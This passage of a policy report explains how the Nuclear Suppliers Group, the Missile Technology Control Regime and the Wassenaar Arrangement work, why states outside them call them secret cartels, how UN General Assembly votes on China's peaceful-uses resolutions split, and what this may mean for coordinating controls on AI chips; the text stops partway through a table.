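# How Export-Control Groups Answer to the States They Exclude: Nuclear, Missile and Arms Suppliers, and Lessons for AI Chips

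## What the three supplier regimes are and who stands outside them

Export controls are national laws that require companies to get their government's permission before selling certain goods abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which are goods such as vacuum pumps, lasers and machine tools that serve ordinary industry but can also help to build a weapon. One country's refusal achieves little if another country allows the sale. Since the 1970s, exporting states have therefore formed informal groups whose members agree on which goods to control and on what grounds to refuse a sale.

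The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has 48 members, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has 35, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms, has 42. A fourth supplier regime, the Australia Group, covers chemical and biological goods. No treaty created any of them. Most states belong to none of these groups, though many buy the goods they cover and a good number apply the groups' lists in their own law. Some of these outside states have long called the groups secret cartels. Governments that now coordinate export controls on AI chips will probably face a similar complaint.

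### Two articles of one treaty

The argument starts with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars every other party from acquiring nuclear weapons. Two of its articles are in tension over trade.

Under Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each party undertakes not to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. But Article IV affirms an inalienable right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits the parties to facilitating the fullest possible exchange of equipment,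 materials and information to that end.

A supplier that sells fuel for an inspected reactor satisfies both articles. Article III.2 sets a minimum for the exporter, but it has no rule for cases where a buyer accepts inspection and the exporter still distrusts it. Article IV gives the buyer a right to take part in the exchange without requiring any particular supplier to sell or any particular item to be offered.

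The treaty's parties have never settled this at their review conferences, held roughly every five years, and either side can quote the texts they have agreed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints these texts. In 1990 the committee that dealt with exports urged all states to adopt the suppliers' requirements for sales to countries outside the treaty, and in the same paragraph asked suppliers to ensure that those requirements did not hamper purchases for peaceful nuclear energy. The 2000 conference repeated the second request, applying it to any supplier arrangement, and added that such arrangements should be transparent.

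Article III.2 also does not cover know-how, such as the design of a reactor, or dual-use goods. Argentina's delegate, speaking for the NSG at the 2022 review conference, gave this as a reason for having the group. A large part of the NSG's lists therefore goes beyond the letter of the treaty. The group's members judged for themselves what the treaty's purpose requires, and outside states had no vote.

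### Why suppliers formed the groups

In 1971, fifteen suppliers and potential suppliers began meeting in Vienna as the Zangger Committee, named after its Swiss chairman. They met to work out what "especially designed or prepared" meant in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not define the phrase. The committee drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers safeguards.

In 1974, India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on heavy water from the United States, according to Louis Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a 2025 brief for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The following year, seven suppliers (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) met in London. The new group could include France, which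 was not an NPT party and so could not join the Zangger Committee. In 1978, the group published its guidelines, the conditions that members apply when they decide on an export.

After that the NSG was dormant until 1991, when its members resumed meeting because of Iraq. Iraq was a party to the NPT, but it had run a secret weapons programme by buying uncontrolled dual-use goods and using them to build controlled equipment. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the members adopted a second control list, for dual-use items, and a procedure for notifying one another of refusals. They also agreed to sell trigger-list items only to non-nuclear-weapon states with full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in the country. Article III.2 requires only inspection of the material connected with the sale. The NSG's current account of itself, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication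 Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), stresses that the NPT's parties endorsed this stricter condition at their 1995 conference. This counts in the group's favour, though the suppliers had by then been applying the condition for three years.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The G7 countries founded it in 1987 to address nuclear weapons, and its members added chemical and biological weapons in 1992, according to the MTCR's website. Category I, the stricter of its list's two tiers, covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres, together with their main subsystems. Members should refuse to export these in all but rare cases, whatever the buyer wants them for, and should never export the factories that make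 them. Category II covers components, dual-use goods and other complete systems with the same range, which members judge case by case. Space launch vehicles fall into Category I because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also deliver a warhead, so a country that wants only to launch weather satellites faces the same restrictions.

From 1950 until March 1994, the United States and sixteen allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from communist states. When the Cold War ended, CoCom's members negotiated a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. They reached agreement in December 1995 and adopted its founding document in July 1996, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The new arrangement is not directed against a named enemy, and Russia is a member. Its members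 aim to prevent "destabilizing accumulations" of conventional arms and related dual-use goods, largely by sharing more information about their transfers.

| | NSG | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1975, after India's nuclear test | 1987, by the G7 | 1996, as successor to CoCom |
| Members | 48 | 35 | 42 |
| Goods | Nuclear items; nuclear-related dual-use items | Missiles, drones and the means to make them | Conventional arms; related dual-use items |
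| Sharpest restriction | Full-scope safeguards for trigger-list items | Ban on exporting Category I factories | None absolute; national discretion |
| No-undercut rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Administration | No secretariat; Japan is point of contact | No secretariat; France is point of contact | Small secretariat in Vienna |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |

### One pump, from order to refusal

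Suppose a manufacturer in an NSG member state wants to sell a large vacuum pump to a factory in a state outside the group. The buyer says the factory coats glass, but uranium enrichment plants also use pumps of this kind.

The manufacturer first checks the control list. The 2019 version of the NSG's dual-use list, which the IAEA published in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), covers a vacuum pump only if its inlet is at least 380 millimetres wide, it moves at least 15 cubic metres of gas per second and it can reach a vacuum better than 13.3 millipascals.

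The list binds manufacturers only after a government turns it into national law. South Africa's Department of Trade and Industry did this in its *Declaration of Certain Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials and Related Technology Items* (2002). The minister declared every item in the NSG's document a controlled good under a South African act of 1993.

The manufacturer applies to its own government for a licence to export the pump. In the United States, the Department of Commerce licenses dual-use goods and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear equipment and material, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* leaflet. Under the guidelines, the licensing office should get a statement from the buyer of what the pump is for and where it will be installed, and an assurance that neither the pump nor any copy of it will be used for a nuclear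 explosive or in an uninspected nuclear plant. If the buyer's country does not adhere to the guidelines, the office should also ask for a promise to seek the supplier's consent before passing the pump on to a third country.

Officials then judge whether the export carries an "unacceptable risk of diversion". They check whether the buyer's country has joined the NPT or a similar treaty and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work. They ask whether a pump of this size suits glass coating, and whether this buyer has a plausible reason to coat glass. They also look for a history of secret purchases, earlier refusals or diverted goods, and consider whether the country's own export controls would stop the pump from being sent on to another country. No single factor decides the case, and two careful officials with the same file could disagree.

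A pump built specially for an enrichment plant would instead be a trigger-list item. Reitmann explains that the NSG sets conditions of supply for these items, whereas its dual-use guidelines offer only criteria for judgement. A non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards could not receive the pump, apart from a few narrow exceptions and the waiver that members gave India in 2008. Even a smaller, unlisted pump could need a licence. Since 2004 the guidelines have included a "catch-all" provision, under which members should require a licence for any item that may be intended for a nuclear explosive.

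If the officials approve, the pump ships, and no other member has to agree. If they refuse, their government sends the other members a confidential denial notification. If the factory then tries a manufacturer in a second member state, the no-undercut rule requires that state's government to consult the first before approving essentially the same export. Without this rule, Reitmann notes, a buyer could keep trying other member states until one approved the sale.

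The rule may bind the second government less tightly than its name suggests. The NSG's wording requires only consultation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes a stronger purpose, which is that members share a refusal so that the others can refuse as well. Since every government decides for itself, the second one may still sell after consulting. The MTCR has the same rule. Wassenaar does not, although its members consult one another before they deliver arms into regions of high tension.

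The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) does not approve or refuse the pump at any step. Its published answers to common questions say that it takes no collective decisions on licence applications and has no mechanism for limiting supply. That is accurate but rather narrow, because the members jointly settle which pumps need a licence, what counts against a buyer and who hears about a refusal. The factory faces something closer to a common front, since other suppliers learn of its first refusal, yet its government has no joint decision to contest.

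Cooperation among members has been weakening, though. Reitmann reports that they share less information as relations between some of them have soured, and that they are reluctant to give sensitive material to governments they regard as rivals. If a government never receives notice of another member's denial, it doesn't know to consult that member.

### Consensus without legal force

All three regimes decide by consensus, so any member can veto a change to the guidelines or control lists, or the admission of a new member. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in June 2026 that Russia, which belongs to all three, has been blocking new entries on the lists. Since 2022 Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals. Some of its members have nonetheless put controls on quantum computers and semiconductors into national or European Union law after discussing them in the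 group.

Any Wassenaar member can veto a change to the control lists, as Russia's behaviour shows. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile seems to contradict this when it says that Wassenaar, unlike the older CoCom, has no such veto, but the same profile says that Wassenaar decides by consensus. The remark makes better sense as a point about how governments apply the lists, since each keeps some discretion over this once the members have agreed on a list.

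That discretion follows from the regimes' lack of legal force. The MTCR describes itself as an "informal political understanding" that imposes no legally binding obligations, and it has no system for checking compliance; members who doubt one another's conduct take it up bilaterally. The NSG does not verify its members' conduct either. Reitmann cites the example of Russia, which supplied nuclear fuel and equipment to India between the late 1990s and 2007, although India lacked full-scope safeguards. Russia claimed that two exceptions in the guidelines allowed this, one for exports essential to the safety of a reactor and one for contracts older than the 1992 condition. Other members said the evidence for both claims was thin, but they could do little more than criticize.

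### How outside states come to apply lists they did not write

The regimes' control lists have no legal force, but in 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 made them matter to governments that had not agreed on them. The resolution legally obliges every UN member to establish and enforce effective domestic controls to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, including controls over related materials. It supplies no control list of its own, so a government that wants to comply has to get one elsewhere.

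Writing a control list from scratch takes physicists, engineers and years of work. The regimes' lists are public, tested and free, so many governments copy them. According to Reitmann, smaller economies often adopt a package that combines the lists of all the major regimes, and many use the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation as the model. An entry can begin in a closed meeting of 48 governments, pass into a European regulation and become criminal or customs law in a country that had no say in it. Countries also adopt Wassenaar's list as part of the package, even though Resolution 1540 does not cover conventional arms.

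The Security Council created the duty, and copying saves a small government a great deal of trouble, so it would be too simple to call this imposition. Reitmann judges that some of the world's largest shipping hubs, which lie outside all the regimes, have become role models in applying export controls. Still, the copying weakens the idea that the regimes are private arrangements among their members.

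### Four kinds of outside state

Membership gives a state a say in the rules, a veto, and access to confidential information about export refusals and suspicious buyers. But the MTCR's guidelines make no distinction between sales to members and sales to others, and its members have stated that membership gives no state a right to another member's technology. The NSG also applies its guidelines to trade among members. States outside a regime differ greatly in how much they want the benefits of membership.

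Some states have applied to join a regime and not been admitted. India and Pakistan have both sought to join the NSG, but its members have not reached consensus on either. China has been in the NSG since 2004, but its applications to the MTCR and Wassenaar stalled over members' concerns about its proliferation record, and SIPRI adds that China's interest then declined. "Refused applicant" is shorthand for these states, though a regime rarely issues a formal refusal; the application just fails to reach consensus. A state can also belong to some regimes and not others, as India does, having joined the MTCR in 2016 and Wassenaar in 2017 while remaining outside the NSG.

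Adherents are states that have declared they will apply a regime's guidelines but are not members. To adhere to the NSG, a state writes to the head of the IAEA. The NSG's *Adherence* page lists six such states: Israel (2004), India, Pakistan and Namibia (all 2016), Jordan (2017) and the United Arab Emirates (2022). India and Pakistan made their declarations nine days apart. Adherence gives a state no rights or privileges, and the NSG does not check whether the state applies the guidelines.

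A much larger number of states do not want a seat. Many export little that is on the lists, and the NSG expects a new member to be able to supply or at least tranship such items. These states deal with the regimes mainly as buyers, or as governments trying to satisfy Resolution 1540. Their attitude can change, and SIPRI names India and Mexico as countries that once distrusted the regimes for holding back advanced technology but later joined one or more of them.

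The last group is the targets of concern, the states whose weapons programmes the controls exist to slow. North Korea is the clearest case, because Security Council resolutions forbid the supply of any NSG-controlled item to it. CoCom chose its targets by their politics, but the present regimes write their controls without reference to particular countries. Individual governments decide which states are targets when they consider a licence, or the Security Council decides for them. That decision can come too late, as it did with Iraq, which was an NPT member in good standing while it bought the parts for its weapons programme. After the programme was discovered, the NSG's members agreed in 1994 on the Non-Proliferation Principle, under which a supplier should authorise a transfer only once it is satisfied that the goods will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even when the buyer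 has signed every treaty that the guidelines mention.

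## The critics' case against a closed club of suppliers

Critics of the supplier regimes make four complaints, often in the same speech: members write rules for states that have no vote on them, work in secret, withhold technology that treaties promise, and pass off commercial or political advantage as security. A government can believe any one of these without believing the rest, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

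The most persistent critic is the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries formed during the Cold War as an alternative to both blocs. According to SIPRI (2024), its members have long complained that trade restrictions hamper their treaty right to peaceful technology. Two members, Iran and Pakistan, still press this case against the suppliers. India, also a member, did so until its 2005 agreement with the United States on civil nuclear trade offered it a way back into the market. Since 2021 the most active critic has been China, which is odd because China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) since 2004 and can block any of its decisions.

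### Rules made without the states that follow them

This complaint is strongest when it starts from the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, and Article IV promised them peaceful nuclear trade. A smaller group of states then added its own conditions, and after Resolution 1540 many states outside the group copied its lists into their law. A customs officer in one of those states may now stop a vacuum pump because its inlet measures 380 millimetres, a threshold that nobody from that country helped choose.

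The Non-Aligned Movement would rather deal with proliferation through "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs quotes this phrase with approval in its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024). Under such agreements, buyers would help write the rules, and the same rules would bind everyone. The NPT hardly meets that standard, since it allows five states to keep nuclear weapons.

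China goes further in the same paper and describes taking part in the governance of export controls as an "inalienable right" of all states. The phrase echoes Article IV, where it refers to developing nuclear energy, not to joining a suppliers' group. China's demand has also grown. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Export Controls* (2021) asked for "increased representation" of developing countries when states coordinate their controls. The Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) called for the right of all states to take part in making the rules to be "fully guaranteed".

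The complaint is stronger against the lists than against the guidelines. The NPT leaves export decisions to each party, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group points out, so a supplier needs nobody's permission to refuse a sale. It's hard to see why 48 suppliers should lose that freedom by agreeing on when to use it. But a government that has to enforce a list written by others must pay for licensing officers and customs checks, and its own companies lose orders. The Security Council has left it little practical alternative.

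### What outside states cannot see

All three regimes publish their control lists, but outside states cannot see the reasoning behind an entry or a refusal.

Before NSG members add a dual-use item to the control list, they ask whether proliferators have sought it, whether governments can control it and whether controlling it would do any good. They also consider how many suppliers make it and how much of it ordinary industry uses. The group publishes these questions, which are sensible, but not its answers. If glass manufacturers in an outside state think the threshold for pumps covers too much of their trade, they have no published reasoning to challenge.

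China's request on this point is fairly modest. In its working paper, it encourages the regimes to explain "the necessity and rationality of tightening control on certain items" and to consider other countries' suggestions. Members could probably do much of this without revealing which companies a smuggler had approached.

Refusals are harder to make public. A denial notification may rest on intelligence about one buyer, and publishing it would warn that buyer and anyone working with it. But this confidentiality harms an honest factory that comes under suspicion by mistake, because the factory may never learn what one government told another about it and so cannot correct the error.

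### The treaty right to peaceful technology

According to SIPRI, the NPT, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 all recognise a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology. But none of the three obliges a party to transfer anything, and all set requirements that must be met before a transfer. The complaint therefore fails as a legal claim to a particular piece of equipment.

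The critics' case is stronger as a complaint about good faith. Developing countries accepted inspections and gave up weapons on the understanding that cooperation would follow, and they can reasonably ask what that promise was worth if suppliers keep lengthening their control lists. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, makes a related complaint that bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divide their resources unevenly between security work and programmes that help countries use the technology.

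The treaties also cover only part of what the regimes control. No comparable treaty contains a promise of access to rockets or conventional arms, so this argument is weak when applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) or the Wassenaar Arrangement.

China has dealt with that gap by widening the right. Article IV of the NPT covers only nuclear energy, and only for parties that respect the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons. *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), a UN General Assembly resolution that China drafted, recognises an inalienable right of "all States" to exchange equipment, materials and information for any peaceful purpose. China says in the working paper that this right follows from each state's right to development, not from obeying non-proliferation rules. On that view, Pakistan, which never joined the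 NPT, has the same claim as Brazil, and the claim covers computer chips as well as reactors. The resolution does add that states should not abuse the right for proliferation purposes.

### Advantage presented as security

China has made this complaint more sharply than anyone. In its 2021 white paper, it objected to states that abuse multilateral export-control mechanisms "for the purposes of discrimination and exclusion". In 2025 it accused a handful of countries of a "small yard with high fences" mentality, a phrase American officials had used to describe strict controls on a few key technologies. China wrote that these countries restrict the developing world's peaceful use of science in the name of non-proliferation.

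China's working paper answers the usual defence of export controls, which is that they affect very little trade. It says that "a certain country", evidently the United States, claims that controls apply to less than one percent of global trade and that officials refuse only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. China replies that the one percent consists of cutting-edge equipment, which poorer countries need in order to catch up. It adds that the refused applications come mostly from developing countries, which will therefore stay at the low end of the international division of labour. The reply about cutting-edge goods is fair, since a small share of world trade can matter enormously to a country trying to build an industry. But China offers no figures for its claim about who gets refused.

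The best evidence of mixed motives comes from American officials. They have justified controls on advanced semiconductors by arguing that China's military would otherwise benefit. SIPRI notes that they have also described export controls and subsidies as ways to stay ahead of other states in key technologies. A competitor who hears both explanations will naturally believe the second. Still, the United States imposed these controls alone or with a few allies, so they are better evidence about American policy than about the NSG or the MTCR.

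China draws much the same distinction. In the working paper it quotes approvingly the NSG's promise that it will not hinder nuclear trade unjustly, Wassenaar's that it targets no state or group of states, and the MTCR's that it does not mean to impede national space programmes. It is angry instead at an unnamed country that, it says, openly wants to rebuild CoCom, the Western embargo committee of the Cold War. China also runs export controls of its own, under a 2020 law and a dual-use list that took effect in December 2024, and it defends every state's sovereign right to do so. It endorses the Non-Aligned call for universal agreements, but it asks the existing regimes only to "maintain their technical nature" and keep their promises, which is a much smaller demand than replacing them.

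### Does the word "cartel" fit?

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to restrict supply, divide markets or fix prices, and who punish members who break the agreement. The NSG fits parts of this definition quite well and others not at all.

The NSG sets no prices and no production quotas. Its members' companies compete for reactor contracts, and each government decides on its own licences. Most members are also major importers of nuclear goods, so an agreement to raise prices would hurt many of them. The NSG's standard reply to the charge is that it has no mechanism for limiting supply. That is right about quantities, because a buyer who meets the conditions can order as much as it can pay for.

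It is less convincing about particular buyers. Members have agreed not to sell trigger-list items to most countries that lack full-scope safeguards, and the no-undercut rule makes a second supplier consult before it fills an order that another has refused. Without this rule, a government that turned down a sale on security grounds could see a competitor make it instead, and would be slower to refuse the next time. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is fairly open about this commercial side, saying that it harmonises standards so that "the normal process of commercial competition" does not end up spreading nuclear weapons. In effect, its members have agreed not to win customers by asking for weaker safeguards, much as the members of a cartel agree not to win them by cutting prices.

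The NSG differs from companies that divide a market, which assign each buyer to one of themselves so that the buyer is still supplied. When the no-undercut rule works as its supporters hope, no member makes the sale. Competition lawyers call an agreement among rivals to turn away a particular buyer a group boycott. That term fits the NSG better than "cartel", although each member remains free to sell after consulting.

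Enrichment and reprocessing are the critics' best example. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium atoms that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both can supply a power station or a bomb, so NSG members agree to exercise "particular caution" before they export the plants or the know-how. A country that cannot buy an enrichment plant has to buy enriched fuel from someone who owns one. The main commercial enrichers are Russia, China, France and Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, and all those countries belong to the NSG. The security risk would justify the restraint even if no member sold fuel. But the restraint also protects the members' fuel business, and Iran, which insists on its right to enrich, has some cause to point this out.

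A cartel also needs a way to punish cheats, and the NSG has almost none. When Russia supplied India despite the full-scope safeguards condition, the other members could do little more than criticise it. The NSG does urge every government to adhere to its guidelines, which a cartel would also want, since outsiders who keep selling freely often break cartels up.

Calling the NSG a boycott is kinder than calling it a cartel, but the criticism still applies. Whether a boycott is fair depends on its grounds, and the states that the NSG's members refuse to supply had no say in choosing those grounds. This is the same complaint that China took to the United Nations, that states have no vote on the rules applied to them.

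### The peaceful-uses resolutions

In October 2021, China submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament before the General Assembly takes its final vote. It was China's first arms-control proposal at the UN in 30 years, according to *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021). *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) lists 26 co-sponsors, including the NSG members Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, as well as Pakistan and Cuba. The Assembly adopted the first version on 24 December 2021, according to the UN's entry for *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (UN General Assembly, 2021). China submitted new versions in 2022, 2024 and 2026.

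| General Assembly vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| December 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
| December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

The opposition has stayed at 53 votes while support has grown by more than a third. SIPRI found that 15 states started voting yes between 2022 and 2024, and four stopped. Of the 15, only Liberia and Nauru had voted against the earlier version. The others, including Brazil and Colombia, had abstained or not voted.

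Such a resolution is not binding, and the demands in the 2024 text are mild. The Assembly urges states to take concrete measures to promote peaceful cooperation, without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations, and "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken". A government that believes its controls are compatible with its obligations can vote for this without changing them. The Assembly also encourages states to keep talking, to identify gaps and perhaps to formulate "guiding principles", and it puts the subject on the agenda for 2026.

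The preamble uses stronger language, which China changed between the 2022 and 2024 versions. In 2022 the Assembly noted with concern that undue restrictions on exports "persist". In 2024 it called them "undue and increasing", singled out "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law", and objected to attempts to impose such measures through non-proliferation control arrangements, the UN's term for groups like the supplier regimes. China says in its working paper that it took this wording from summit documents of the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77.

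The text became softer on membership. The 2022 version said the regimes should be "transparent and open to participation by all states". Taken literally, this would have opened the NSG to Iran and North Korea and ended any test for admission. The 2024 version calls only for regimes that are "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". Since the members decide what those mandates are, they would still control admission. SIPRI reads the change as support for a less radical overhaul. The 2024 text is also more cautious about access to technology. By China's own summary, the earlier resolution wanted the regimes to ensure "no restrictions" on peaceful technology that developing countries need, whereas the 2024 text rules out only "undue" ones. Over the two years, China relaxed its demands on membership while pressing harder on the conduct of some members.

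The First Committee passed the fourth version at the end of October 2026. According to the foreign ministry's summary in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the resolution again urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations and calls for a stronger role for the UN. The full Assembly adopted it in early December. Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, said it had again passed with a high vote but gave no figure.

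### Who voted for it

In the First Committee's roll call in November 2024, the draft passed by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions, and the split closely followed NSG membership. Of the group's 48 members, 40 voted against, making up three quarters of the opposition. Mexico and Serbia abstained, while Belarus, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa voted in favour. The other 96 votes in favour came from states outside the group.

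Brazil's vote is perhaps the most surprising. It abstained in 2022, then voted in favor just as it was finishing its terms as chair of both the NSG and the MTCR. South Africa, which has supported every version, chaired the NSG when the Assembly voted. Argentina, another recent NSG chair, moved from abstaining to voting against.

The committee also voted separately on the paragraph about "undue and increasing restrictions" and kept it by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions. Five states that supported the resolution as a whole abstained on that paragraph: Brazil, Iran, Myanmar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The roll call does not record their reasons, but Singapore and the Emirates are trading hubs that depend on good relations with Western suppliers, which may explain their caution. Iran's abstention is harder to explain, because Iran has complained about such restrictions for decades.

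India voted against the paragraph and then abstained on the whole text. It had once led the criticism of the suppliers and still has no seat in the NSG, but it would no longer endorse the central charge. By then it had joined the MTCR and Wassenaar, and it had its own reasons to deny China a diplomatic success, so its vote is weak evidence that the charge is wrong.

Some governments that follow the suppliers' export-control rules evidently still resent how the suppliers make them. Of the NSG's six adherents, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates voted for the resolution, Israel voted against it and India abstained.

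### Is it really about American chips?

Many states and commentators instead see the resolutions as an attempt by China to discredit the controls that the United States and its allies have placed on its access to advanced semiconductors, chip-making equipment and quantum computers. SIPRI reports that some governments said this more or less openly during the 2024 debates. They also said that China's strategy of military-civil fusion, under which the Chinese armed forces draw on civilian technology, makes it hard to trust any Chinese buyer's promise of peaceful use.

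The timing partly supports them. China submitted its first draft a year before the United States announced broad chip controls in October 2022, although American restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese companies were already in place. The phrases about "increasing" restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures" came later, as the controls tightened. By December 2026, China was making the connection itself. 万 and 曹 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, that Guo introduced the newest resolution by talking about artificial intelligence and the widening technological gap between North and South. He also condemned those who abuse export controls to build a "sci-tech iron curtain".

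China's motive does not explain why about a hundred other governments voted with it, since few of them have any prospect of building advanced chips. China has worked hard for their votes and framed the issue to suit them. When it introduced the 2022 draft, its representative complained that unreasonable restrictions on developing countries had received too little attention, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. But the grievance is older than the chip dispute, and the Non-Aligned Movement had pressed it long before China did. SIPRI concludes that China tapped into a wider resentment. Part of it concerns the regimes and how they admit members. Perhaps more of it concerns national export controls and the sanctions of the United States, the European Union and other Western states, which no supplier regime can lift.

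So far the resolutions have done little damage. China still works in the NSG as it did before, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has disrupted the regimes far more than any UN vote. The longer-term risk comes from governments that voted "yes" but apply the regimes' lists at home. Many of them built their export-control systems with Western training and advice. If they lost interest in that help and stopped updating their lists, the regimes would be significantly weaker, and the members could do little about it.

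## The members' case for published rules and confidential meetings

Members of the supplier regimes answer the charge of secrecy by pointing out that anyone can read their guidelines and control lists, and that only their meetings and the sensitive information governments exchange are confidential. They add that a member that buys a reactor has to give the same assurances as an outside state. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) increasingly describe it as a provider of public goods. The guidelines fit that description in one respect, since any government can copy them for free.

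In the paper they use to explain the group, the members also acknowledge that it is understandable for states with no part in making the guidelines to suspect them of withholding technology, but they deny that this is their aim. The IAEA circulated the latest version of this paper in May 2026. The members' only argument in it for closed meetings is that confidentiality allows frank discussion and so makes consensus easier to reach.

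### From the London meetings to INFCIRC/254

At first the members kept even the rules secret. The seven governments that began meeting in London in 1975 wanted the talks kept secret too, but the press soon heard of them. Drawing on British archives, Stewart (2025) reports in *Finally a functional regime* that a British official complained to the Americans when the *Financial Times* published an article on the state of the talks that October. The official said the article could lose them France's cooperation. France had warned from the start that it would not join any formal institution, and it did not want a nuclear version of CoCom.

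The nuclear supplier governments had settled most of the guidelines by the end of 1975, but keeping them secret was impractical because manufacturers could hardly obey rules they had never seen. Several governments also worried about looking like a cartel. At their last full meeting of the decade, in September 1977, the members agreed to publish the guidelines. Fifteen governments sent the text to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in January 1978, and the agency issued it the following month as INFCIRC/254.

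An INFCIRC, or information circular, is a document that the IAEA distributes to its member states, often at a government's request and without adopting the contents as its own. Outside states could learn from INFCIRC/254 what the suppliers had decided, but they had no part in the decision. The text was at least available in languages they could use. The index in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* lists later revisions in English, French, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, and some in Chinese.

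After the rules were published, the suppliers held no full meetings for 13 years. Stewart attributes this mainly to France's refusal to require full-scope safeguards and to a change in American priorities under President Carter. French officials also argued that another meeting would revive developing countries' suspicion that suppliers were combining against them. As early as 1976, British officials had signs that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with many ordinary uses, to run centrifuges for enriching uranium. Because the group was not meeting, they had to ask other supplier governments one at a time to stop such sales.

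When the NSG revived, it became somewhat more open. In April 1992 it issued its first public statement after a meeting, and later that year the IAEA published the new dual-use guidelines as Part 2 of INFCIRC/254. The amended 1978 guidelines became Part 1.

At their 1995 conference, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) called for greater transparency in nuclear export controls. The NSG set up a working group on transparency the next year, and in September 1997 the IAEA published INFCIRC/539, the first version of the members' explanatory paper. The working group also led to seminars for non-member states and a public website, which opened in 2002.

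INFCIRC/254 contains the rules, and INFCIRC/539 is the members' account of where the rules came from and how the group works. They have revised the account nine times, including five times in years when the NPT's parties held a review conference, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, told that year's conference on the NSG's behalf that the group had made the newest revision in advance of the meeting. The members evidently write the account for the audience most likely to complain, so it is useful for learning their case but is a poor substitute for minutes of their meetings.

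### The missile and arms regimes

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) likewise publishes its guidelines and control list. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), a note on changes to the European Union's own list, refers readers to the public MTCR list of March 2024.

The Wassenaar Arrangement publishes its founding document, which also sets out what members will not disclose. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011), members keep confidential everything they exchange, how they use it, and "any discussion among Participating States". They decide by consensus what to make public, so a single government can block a document's publication.

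They have still published a good deal. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) runs to about 90 pages and includes the criteria for choosing dual-use items and guidelines for countries that want to join. Its members also issue a statement each December. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports changes to the entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, among others. It also reports that the members dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they no longer thought had any military significance.

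That gives an outside state a real, if brief, explanation for a change. But the chair mentioned only successful proposals, although SIPRI has found that several major proposals have failed since 2022. On admission, the chair reported only that members had "reviewed the progress of current membership applications", without naming the applicants.

| | NSG | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement |
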